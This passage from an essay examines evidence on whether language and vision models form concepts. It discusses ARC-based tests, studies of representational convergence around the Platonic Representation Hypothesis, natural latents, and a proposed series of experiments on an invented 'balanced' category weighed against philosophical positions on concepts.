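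A more serious problem is that the definition counts every departure from *f*\* as a misunderstanding. A person who understands second cousins can get lost in a family tree, and economists who can define a sunk cost sometimes fail to notice one, so their answers would also differ from *f*\* somewhere. Showing that the models' pattern of errors is distinctively non-human would require comparing their error rates with those of people who had given correct definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of mistakes that such people would not make, and some are convincing, but examples do not show how often either group makes mistakes.

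They have a better reply to the objection that one definition is too little evidence. They simulated a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and it predicted later success only modestly better than the definition alone.

In a separate check, models each produced an example of a concept and later judged whether their own example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2 per cent. So at least this kind of incoherence was not a fixed feature of language models, even in early 2025.

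### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to models from 2026, replacing the familiar concepts with rules from ARC puzzles, which a model has to work out from examples. For each rule, besides giving the usual answer, the model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, make up a new pair, repair a spoiled pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. Programs checked all the answers. The researchers used public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, some of which were probably in the models' training data, and 50 new puzzles that they made by hand.

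| Model | Usual answer, public puzzles (%) | All five uses, public (%) | Usual answer, new puzzles (%) | All five uses, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

Kimi scored lowest on the usual answer, but on the five uses it scored well above MiniMax and about the same as Claude. So the score on the usual answer is a poor guide to how flexibly a model can use a rule it has found.

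Some of the drop arises because succeeding at all five uses is harder than succeeding at one. GPT-5.4 succeeded at each use between 74 and 85 per cent of the time. It succeeded at all five on 47 per cent of the public puzzles, compared with the 34 per cent expected if success at each use were independent of success at the others.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether varied testing finds failures that repetition would miss. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five uses. One round of five different uses exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while five rounds of a single use did so in 20.2 per cent. The difference is probably real but small. Most of the failures that the five uses exposed on these puzzles seem to come from general unreliability, and a smaller share from rules that work for one purpose but not another.

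The finding closest to the potemkin study's comes from Beger and colleagues, who looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with the wrong answer in only 21.1 per cent of these cases, and the researchers conclude that models often contradict rules they have correctly stated. But we should expect low agreement, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The error rates are more informative. After writing a correct program, GPT-5.4 misjudged 90 of 3,185 pairs of grids, about 3 per cent, and MiniMax misjudged about 17 per cent. When asked to make up a new pair, GPT-5.4 failed about 18 per cent of the time.

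Each of these requests also began a new conversation, so the model could not see the program it had written and had to infer the rule again from the examples, possibly arriving at a different one. A person who has solved a puzzle remembers the solution, so a closer comparison with people would keep the program in the conversation when asking for the other uses. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. Claude's score for all five uses was 37.6 per cent when it could think before answering and 21.8 per cent when it could not, so more effort might raise the other scores too.

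The models had the most trouble spotting mistakes that people had made. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 never accepted a pair in which the researchers had only changed the colour of a patch, but it accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers that came from people. Many of those answers follow a rule close to the right one, so rejecting them requires knowing the rule's exact limits, which the examples may not settle. In one puzzle, the position of a grey square in a row of three determines the colour of the whole row, but the examples don't establish what should happen in a row of nine. One published extension divides the longer row into thirds, which agrees with every example but isn't the only possibility. Beger and colleagues sensibly kept such extensions out of their main scores.

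### Ten cases of one rule

A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles covering the 16 ConceptARC concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in the original puzzles. They tested models whose weights anyone can download, so their results don't cover the strongest systems.

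The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. If its chance of success had been 63 per cent on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about one puzzle in a hundred. So it seems to have a rule that works every time for some puzzles. For most of the others, it either had a rule that covered only some cases or had the right rule but made mistakes applying it. An ordinary ARC score, based on one or two test grids per puzzle, would not distinguish these cases.

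Scores also varied by concept. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83 per cent on puzzles about the centre of a grid, but only 36 on *same and different* and 33 on *count*. The low *count* score doesn't show that models lack the concept of number, because results also depend on what a solver has to draw. In the 2025 study, o3 scored 80 per cent on *count* and people scored 61, but the answer was usually a short row of squares. In the new puzzles, a solver has to draw the count as coloured stripes over the original grid. The comparison is loose because a different model took each test.

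Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. When given three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, this rose to 58 per cent, more than any of the language models achieved with three. Many puzzles that seem to test whether a system can form a rule at all may therefore test how few examples it needs to form one.

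Qwen3.5-27B's activations were more similar for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring, than for puzzles that shared a concept such as *inside and outside*. The similarity remained when the researchers compared only grids that looked alike. They have not yet tested whether changing these activations changes the answers, so it is unknown whether the model uses this grouping.

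### Good and poor examples

All of these tests treat a concept as a rule with a definite boundary. Many everyday concepts also have better and worse examples. Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, though they agree that both are birds.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues used ratings from that period to compare people's categories with those of language models. They grouped the models' vectors for words such as "robin" and "chair", and the groups matched the human categories fairly well. But the vectors reflected typicality only weakly. A word for a typical bird was not reliably closer to "bird" than a word for an unusual one.

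Shani and colleagues also compared how much detail the models' and people's categories keep. Their measure adds two quantities. The first is the information needed to say which category a thing belongs to, which is 1 bit for eight animals in two equal groups and 2 bits if they are in four. The second is how much the members of a group differ from each other, which usually falls as the groups become smaller. A lower total means a more efficient grouping. By this measure the models' groupings were more efficient than people's. They suggest that human categories are less efficient because they preserve distinctions that are useful in particular situations.

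The result fits the pattern of the ARC studies, in which models make many of the same distinctions as people but for partly different reasons. It is weaker evidence about whether models have the concepts. The vectors mostly came from the start of the network, before a model has taken the rest of a sentence into account, and later layers might track typicality better. Typicality also doesn't determine whether something falls under a concept. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know that a number is either odd or not. A model with no such preference could still have the concept *odd number*.

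## Do different systems form the same concepts?

People and Gemini gave different rules for the same ARC puzzle, and both rules fitted the examples, so the choice between them reflected the solver's habits rather than the puzzle. A category that many separately trained systems form is less likely to be one system's habit and may reflect something in the world. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all learned from the same data.

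### Comparing networks by their neighbours

We can compare two networks by checking which items produce similar activations within each one. We can't compare their activations number by number, because the fifth activation in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other, and the two layers may not have the same number of activations.

Suppose one network receives pictures of four things and another receives captions for the same pictures. With invented activations:

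| Item | Picture network | Nearest item | Caption network | Nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | (1, 1) | lemon | (5, 0, 1) | lemon |
| Lemon | (3, 1) | tennis ball | (5, 0, 2) | orange |
| Tennis ball | (4, 2) | lemon | (0, 4, 1) | racket |
| Racket | (9, 5) | tennis ball | (0, 4, 3) | tennis ball |

The networks agree on the nearest neighbours of the orange and the racket but not those of the lemon and the ball, so their score is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Researchers usually compare the ten nearest neighbours of each item and average the share that match. The score depends only on which items are neighbours, so it doesn't matter that the orange and the lemon are 2 units apart in one network and 1 in the other.

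With only four pictures and four captions, a score of 0.5 is no evidence of agreement. There are 24 ways to assign the captions to the pictures, and 16 of them score 0.5. The other eight score 0, so the average is one third, which is what we would expect from picking one of the three other items at random.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the model describes the events that produce them.

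Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented photographs in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for each item (the other items it represented most similarly) matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. This was well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but far from complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

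They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple ones. They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a learner makes two observations more similar the more often they occur together, compared with chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together by chance in 1 per cent. If they appear together in 5 per cent, the ratio is 5, and the learner sets their similarity to the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. A learner with only pictures and a learner with only sentences would both arrive at 1.6, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or sentence.

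Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues ask what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases and suggest that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

### What survived the retests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons larger models can look more alike that have nothing to do with what they represent. First, similarity measures that compare the whole pattern of distances or correlations among the items give positive scores even to random numbers, especially when a layer has many activations and there are few items. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a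 high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeated the search for the best layers each time, and counted only agreement above a level the shuffled pairings rarely exceeded. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With the correction, the correlation between one widely used measure of the whole pattern and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near which. They took the name from Aristotle's discussion of relations, not from his view that universals exist in things.

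You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the measures which failed the correction covered the whole set of items but also required distances to match. They separated the two requirements by joining all the items with the shortest possible set of links and comparing only which items were linked. In the example above, both networks link the orange to the lemon and the ball to the racket, so they share two links out of three. This agreement survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capacity, but it weakened as You and colleagues required link lengths to match more closely.

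A third retest, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), is more damaging. The Wikipedia test used only 1,024 items. In so small a set, an item's nearest neighbours may not be much like it, and two networks may share neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that had both learned from pictures, or both from text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. With more items available, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

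The score did not fall when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items. So language and vision models agree on broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions brought the models closer, but only up to between 100 and 250 words. Recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models, though the original trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense.

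These results are compatible because they use different standards of agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange such standards in a partial order from weak to strict. They note that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by the strictest standard, while the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weaker standards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement, since every representation also depends on the data that researchers feed in.

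Two systems could share a concept without meeting the strictest standard. One person may think of cars mainly by make and another mainly by shape, and both have the concept *car*. But shared neighbours are evidence of a shared category only if we know why the items are neighbours. The caption network put the racket next to the ball because people mention them together, not because they are the same kind of thing.

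### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, came closer to testing concepts by using descriptions instead of captions. They showed language models example descriptions paired with the matching words, then had them supply the word for a new description. "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of a round, glowing object in the night sky should both lead to "moon". Llama 3 70B, without post-training, gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

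Xu and colleagues also included the new description among the examples but gave it a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples about other things, the model increasingly gave the right word, so it was not simply copying.

They then measured how similar the model's activations were for each pair of descriptions. After 24 examples, adding more hardly changed the pattern of similarities. Among 67 language models, those that named more than 70 per cent of the descriptions correctly had similar patterns, while those below 50 per cent differed more from one another. Models whose patterns were closer to Llama's also did better on other tests of language and reasoning.

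The same activations predicted some human judgements. In one task, people looked at pictures of three things and chose the odd one out. Llama's activations, which came from written descriptions, predicted 52.4 per cent of the choices. Guessing would get a third right, and because people disagree with one another, no method could be expected to exceed about 67.7 per cent. The predictions were worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. They were better for people's ratings on scales such as how fast animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 scales.

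Xu and colleagues also used brain scans of three people looking at photographs. Llama's activations for a description of each object partly predicted activity across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. A representation built from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity than Llama's activations did in the areas that process an image first. Predicting brain activity from Llama's activations, like a successful probe, shows that the brain and the model carry some of the same information, but not that they use it in the same way. Xu and colleagues say that models may not use these representations when writing ordinary text.

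### Natural abstractions

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that abstracting usually means summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. He holds that these summaries are often short, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of this question precise. A *latent* is something an observer uses to explain its measurements but does not measure directly. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions, which the paper illustrates with two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature.

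- **Redundancy.** Either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.
- **Mediation.** Once we know the temperature, the details of one portion tell us nothing more about the other.

Suppose Alice explains the gas by its temperature and Bob uses another quantity that also accounts for everything the two portions have in common. Since the temperature can be worked out from either portion, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's quantity must contain it. Alice can therefore be sure that her concept translates into Bob's, however strange his is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents guarantee this, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met.

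A blog post with the same title, *Natural Latents*, applies the idea to kinds. A summary of everything relevant to many dogs, without the details of any one dog, would be a natural latent between individual dogs. Such a summary is close to what philosophers have meant by a universal in things.

The theorem's main assumption is that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about what they observe and agree on how to divide it into parts. Someone who expects the next emeralds to be grue makes different predictions from the rest of us, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Natural latents also don't always exist.

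Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees translation between two systems but not that they have the same concepts. Suppose that two photographs of a triangle each reveal its size and tilt and have nothing else in common. Size and tilt together are then a natural latent, but so are *u* and *v* together, two mixtures of size and tilt from which we can calculate both. Alice could think in terms of size and Bob in terms of *u*, and the theorem would still hold.

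Wentworth and Lorell point out, as evidence of convergence, that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. They also cite the features that people can recognise inside networks, the success of merging separate networks, and the study by Huh and colleagues. This evidence fits the hypothesis, but none of it tests whether the concepts are natural latents. Jenner, Lang and Chan make a similar distinction in *Natural Abstractions*, where they separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. They also criticise the progress of the research.

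Human concepts also vary. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Western anthropologists took the island for an emergency harbour. Another commenter accepts that good abstractions are useful but doubts that there is only one good set. Wentworth replies that people need not all use the same abstractions. A tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow, but he doesn't expect two people to have slightly different concepts of it. This is plausible for snow but less so for justice, which, a third commenter points out, probably depends on our social instincts as well as on anything outside us.

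### From agreement to universals

The systems in these studies were not independent, so their agreement gives only weak support to the realist argument that different systems agree because the categories were there to be found. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect agreement on broad categories. All 67 models that Xu and colleagues compared had learned from text, and if people wrote that text using their own categories, we would expect the models to match people's judgements.

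Human categories also reach vision models through labels and captions, and even an unlabelled photograph shows something that a person thought worth photographing. The models also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Systems with the same inductive bias could agree on a category that a differently built learner would never form.

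These explanations probably don't account for everything. Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from how often they occur together in unlabelled photographs, and separately from language models. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours, and the first placed orange between red and yellow. This is a narrow case, and people chose the photographs, but it suggests that some of the structure comes from the things photographed.

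*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if the representations of different systems converged much more, the Platonic hypothesis would not establish a claim about representation and reality. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that some theories, such as those of the ether, were successful even though their central terms refer to nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises the problem illustrated by the frog, whose neural state might mean "fly" or "fly or bee". Even if a thousand frogs all snapped at the same things, their agreement would not tell us which of the two their states represented.

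Agreement between networks also doesn't decide between theories of universals. A nominalist can say that any good learner will pick up the resemblance among dogs, and a moderate realist can say that it will pick up what the dogs have in common, so both expect the networks to agree. Platonists gain the least from the agreement, despite the name of the hypothesis, because a Form cannot have influenced any training data. Huh and colleagues use "platonic representation" to mean a statistical model of events, which are particulars. The findings do count against the view that categories are arbitrary inventions and that each learner might as well have formed different ones.

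Someone who believes that the intellect is immaterial can accept all of this too. Ross would say that two calculators can give the same sums without either adding. Aquinas could compare the networks' agreement to a flock of sheep all recognising a wolf as dangerous without having an intellect.

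## Which tests would count as evidence?

Networks may share a category such as "dog" because they all learned it from human writing. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a category, teaching it to a model and testing what the model does with it. Suppose they call a tray *balanced* if it holds equal numbers of exactly two kinds of item. A tray of three stars and three moons is balanced, but a tray of three stars and four moons is not. The trials would use a meaningless string of letters instead of "balanced", because the English word already appears in the models' training text. No training text applies that string to trays, although many texts mention equal numbers. The tests could therefore show that a model had formed a new category from a relation it had already learned, but not how it acquired the idea of number.

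### Three ways to be right

A model could sort trays correctly in at least three ways. It might have one reusable *variable*, an internal state that takes one value for balanced trays and another for the rest, and that later steps use no matter what question the model is asked. It might rely on a surface shortcut. Or it might recall the labelled examples and give each new tray the label of the most similar example.

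Shortcuts are easy to overlook. A balanced tray, which has equal numbers of two kinds of item, always holds an even number of items. If the items are all the same size, the two kinds also cover equal areas. A model could check for an even total or equal areas without comparing the two numbers.

| Tray | Balanced? | Even total? | Equal areas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars and 3 moons, all one size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
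| 3 stars and 4 moons, all one size | No | No | No |
| 5 stars and 3 moons, all one size | No | Yes | No |
| 4 stars and 2 moons, each moon twice the area of a star | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 stars and 3 moons, each moon twice the area of a star | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two trays cannot distinguish the variable from either shortcut. If an experimenter made every unbalanced tray by adding one more item of the same size, all the trays would have this problem.

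*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. Models saw two pictures with a made-up label such as "XXX" and had to choose which of two further pictures was also an XXX. In one version, the labelled pictures had only a number in common, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. The model could choose three green circles, which matched the number, or five red squares, which matched the objects in one of the labelled pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose by number in 99 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 82.5 per cent.

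Two examples do not settle what an XXX is, so choosing the red squares is not exactly a mistake. Minegishi and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bias rather than a measure of accuracy. A test of "balanced" can be stricter if the examples include unbalanced trays made from the same items as the balanced ones. A model that judged the trays by their items would then get some of the examples wrong.

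### New items and new formats

The first test uses items that were not in the examples, such as keys and buttons, in new numbers and sizes. A model with the variable should do about as well as before, while one that recalls examples should do worse as the trays become less familiar. Researchers can learn more from the pattern of errors than from the score, because each shortcut leads to different mistakes. A model that checks for an even total will wrongly accept five keys and three buttons, and one that compares areas will wrongly reject three small keys and three large buttons.

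Even slight changes to a test can affect the result. Minegishi and colleagues also tested patterns such as small-large-small, and varied the exact colours and sizes while keeping red objects red and small objects small. One small model's rate of choosing by pattern fell from about 75 per cent to about 50, which is chance. The rate for a larger model from the same family fell only from nearly 100 per cent to about 92.

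*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example to explain why success on new items matters. A child sees two shapes and then two faces, and has to say whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. If she succeeds but then fails when arrows replace the faces, even though she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, her internal state at best represents sameness only within a limited range of things.

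In the second test, a model that learned from pictures is given a sentence instead: "The tray holds four forks and four spoons." A model with the variable should succeed if both words and pictures can set it. The area shortcut won't work because the sentence doesn't mention size, and remembered pictures are little help. But the sentence repeats the number word, which creates a new shortcut. Researchers should add balanced trays described without repeating a number, such as "four forks, three spoons and one more spoon", and unbalanced trays whose descriptions repeat a number for some other reason.

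### Reading the state and swapping it

For the third test, researchers train a decoder to separate balanced from unbalanced trays using the model's activations for pictures, then test it on activations for sentences. The decoder should succeed if the model uses one variable for both formats, but perform near chance if the model relies on recall or the area shortcut. A model using the even-total shortcut could also pass, unless some unbalanced trays have even totals. As with any probe, failure would be only weak evidence against a shared variable.

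In the fourth test, researchers intervene by copying the suspected state from a run with four stars and four moons into a run with five stars and three moons. They then ask the model how many moons must be added to balance the tray. The right answer is two, but if later steps rely on the copied state, the model should answer "none". If the model uses the even-total shortcut, copying should change nothing, because both trays hold eight items and the two runs are already in the same state. If the model only recalls labels, copying might make it call the tray balanced but should not affect how many moons it would add.

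Geiger and colleagues found variables of this kind in a small network trained on the task with two pairs. One part of its activations recorded whether the first pair matched, and another part recorded whether the second did. These parts did not correspond to particular neurons, and appeared only after the researchers rotated the axes of the layer, much as *u* and *v* rotate size and tilt. However, Sutter and colleagues tried more flexible mappings on the same task and matched the algorithm on over 80 per cent of exchanges in networks with random weights. So researchers also need to try the swap on an untrained copy of the model, with the same kind of mapping.

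Suppose the model passes but calls seven stars and seven moons unbalanced. Its variable may stand for balance and have misfired, or it may stand for "balanced, but not with seven of each" and have worked correctly. The second description fits the model's behaviour more exactly. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the first: the wider system may treat the answer as an error to correct, and simpler descriptions may predict new behaviour better. Researchers can test for such correction by telling the model it was wrong about the stars and moons, then showing it seven keys and seven buttons.

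A model might also pass the decoder test with one state and the swap test with another, because the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently may not be the ones that most affect the answers. Opiełka and colleagues found this mismatch between heads even when they copied activations from one question format into another. The same state should pass both tests to support the claim that the model has one reusable variable.

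Written reasoning adds a possibility outside the three rivals. Minegishi and colleagues switched off three attention heads in Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, and its rate of choosing by pattern fell from 100 per cent to 50. When they let the damaged model reason in writing, the rate returned to 100 per cent. A model could likewise count forks, count spoons and compare the totals on the page, without any single internal state for balance. That method is general, and anyone who thinks concepts are abilities could accept it as evidence of a concept. Researchers should run every test both with and without written steps, because the two versions may measure different mechanisms.

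### Combining, learning and keeping

In the fifth test, the model must combine the concept with others. Sorting trays into "not balanced" is too easy, since a model using any of the three methods could just reverse its answer. A harder question is: "A tray of stars and moons is not balanced, and it does not have more stars than moons. Which does it have more of?" The answer is moons. With no tray to look at, the model cannot compare areas or find a similar example, and knowing whether the total is even wouldn't help. The variable alone doesn't guarantee success, because the model must also connect balance with "more than".

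The sixth test teaches one copy of the model from examples and another from a definition, which Wu treats as evidence of different abilities. The copy taught from a definition can't rely on recalling examples, because it saw none. If the copy taught from examples learned a shortcut, it would probably accept five stars and three moons while the other copy rejected them. If both copies form the same variable, researchers should be able to move the state from one copy to the other and predict the resulting answers.

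The seventh test is whether the system keeps the concept for later use. Wu describes two systems that learn a category and give identical answers throughout a session, so no test within the session could distinguish them. Afterward, one keeps what it learned and the other returns to its initial state. A chatbot's weights usually don't change during a conversation, so it may need notes to carry the concept into the next one. If a person wrote the definition in those notes, later success shows only that the model can use a definition. If the model worked out the rule from examples and wrote it down itself, the model and its notes together have kept something the model discovered. Wu adds that a failure after someone removes the notes does not mean that the reasoning had taken place in the notes.

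The last test repeats the others on an untrained network and on people. An untrained network cannot answer questions, so it serves mainly as a control for the decoder and swap tests. If a decoder trained on pictures also sorts sentences correctly in a network with random weights, the two sets of trays must differ in some way unrelated to learning about balance.

Human performance provides a standard for how hard a test is. If adults also judge by area when they see a crowded tray for half a second, the same error in a model is no reason to conclude that it lacks the concept. People may also need help to pass a test. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which children as young as two could match relations, but only with some explicit symbolic support.

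### How each result shifts the odds

Some of these results should change our minds more than others. To work out how much, we can estimate how likely a result would be if each rival were correct, multiply that by the rival's current share, and rescale the shares to add up to 100 per cent. The numbers below are invented, and we assume that one of the three rivals is correct.

| | One variable | Shortcut | Recall |
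|---|---|---|---|
| Share before any test | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of passing with new items | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share after a pass | 35% | 59% | 6% |
| Chance of then passing in words | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share after a pass | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Chance that the swap then works | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share after it works | 93% | 6% | Under 1% |

For the first test, the products are 20 × 0.9 = 18 for the variable, 50 × 0.6 = 30 for a shortcut and 30 × 0.1 = 3 for recall. They add up to 51, and 18 is 35 per cent of 51. Passing this test nearly rules out recall, but a shortcut is still the most likely explanation. Passing the test that changes pictures to words is stronger evidence for the variable, because a machine using a shortcut is much less likely to pass it.

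If the swap had failed, the variable's share would have fallen only from 70 per cent to about 50, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. A test that all three rivals would pass equally often, such as sorting trays into "not balanced", would not change the shares.

### Results with the same cause

The calculation goes wrong if several passes have one cause. Suppose the researchers later notice that every unbalanced tray, in pictures and in words, had an odd total. A model that checked whether the total was even could then pass all three tests as often as a model with the variable. If that was the shortcut, the odds between the variable and the shortcut should have stayed at 2 to 5. The variable's share would have risen only from 20 to 29 per cent, because recall had dropped out. The figure of 93 per cent came from treating the three tests as separate obstacles for the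 shortcut, when the same flaw in the trays let it pass all of them.

Adding trials doesn't strengthen the evidence when they all share the same flaw. The main experiment by Minegishi and colleagues had 729 different trials, but in all of them the option with the right pattern used a single shape, as each labelled picture did, while the other option mixed shapes. A model could have chosen the single-shape picture every time and ignored the pattern, and more trials of this kind would not have revealed it. Minegishi and colleagues rebuilt the trials so that both options used a single shape, and the rates for six models changed by no more than two percentage points.

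Each figure in the table should be the chance of a result *given* the results before it. If researchers swap activations along the direction their decoder found, a shortcut that explains the decoder's success probably explains the swap's success too, so the second result should shift the odds less. A result from different trays, a different model or a different method is more valuable.

### Who would change their mind?

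Even if a result proved that the variable exists, it might not settle whether the model has a concept, because people disagree about what a concept requires. The table lists each position and whether success should make its holders more willing to say the machine has the concept *balanced*.

| Position | New items and formats | Decoder and swap agree | Combines it with "not" and "more than" | Learns it from examples | Keeps it for later |
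|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immaterialist | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inferentialist | A little | No | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Grounding theorist | Yes, if pictures are included | A little | No | Yes, from pictures | No |
| Tracking theorist | Yes | Yes | No | A little | No |
| Sceptic about present systems | Yes | Yes, with controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tracking theorists ask only for a state that follows balance, guides behaviour and can be wrong, so the swap is nearly all the evidence they need. They would take some interest in how the model learned, since learning may determine what the state is for. The swap doesn't persuade inferentialists because it tests the mechanism, and they care about what the model can conclude and defend. They also care whether the model keeps the concept, because a speaker has to stand by earlier claims.

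A grounding theorist would find a model that learned from pictures more convincing than one that read a definition, and some would require a robot that could balance a real tray. Sceptics about present systems think a machine could have concepts but suspect that today's models rely on shortcuts and recall. The test results matter most for this position, since repeated failures with unfamiliar items would strengthen it and successes would weaken it.

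### Is the question empirical?

The immaterialist's row contains only "No", so the position fits every possible result. A hypothesis like that usually tells us nothing about the results, but the immaterialist can answer that the claim was never a hypothesis about results. Someone who measures the angle in a chalk semicircle and gets 89 degrees will blame the drawing, not Thales' theorem. Aquinas and Ross likewise argued about what matter could ever do, so a critic has to find a false premise or a faulty step to refute them.

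That answer is fair, but the comparison with geometry makes the argument look stronger than it is. People who follow the proof of Thales' theorem accept its premises, whereas philosophers still dispute whether matter can represent only individuals and whether every physical process is indeterminate between rules. Experiments can't test the position, but that makes it neither weaker nor stronger.

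Philosophical reasoning can change how researchers interpret experiments, as an example from Williams and colleagues shows. Early studies of whether language models know their own states measured only how accurate the models' reports were. Philosophers pointed out that a model might infer accurate reports from training text about similar systems. Researchers later tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Williams and colleagues, who want philosophers to work with interpretability researchers, still think the complaint that armchair theorising gets nowhere is a valid worry about approaches that emphasise arguments from principle.

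The same division applies to "balanced". Experiments can establish whether a model has a general state, meaning one state that controls its answers about pictures and sentences. Whether having such a state counts as having a concept depends on which standard we choose, and people have to argue for that choice. Once we choose a standard, whether a machine has a concept is also an empirical question. If Aquinas's premises are true, whether a machine grasps a universal in his sense is not an empirical question, since those premises rule it out in advance.

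An immaterialist who holds that a model's success at balancing trays is no evidence about whether it has an intellect must say the same of its failures. He cannot then cite a language model's mistakes in long addition as confirmation that machines don't understand number. Menuge can cite such failures because he specified how a machine's lack of reason should show, but he must also count successes as evidence against his view.
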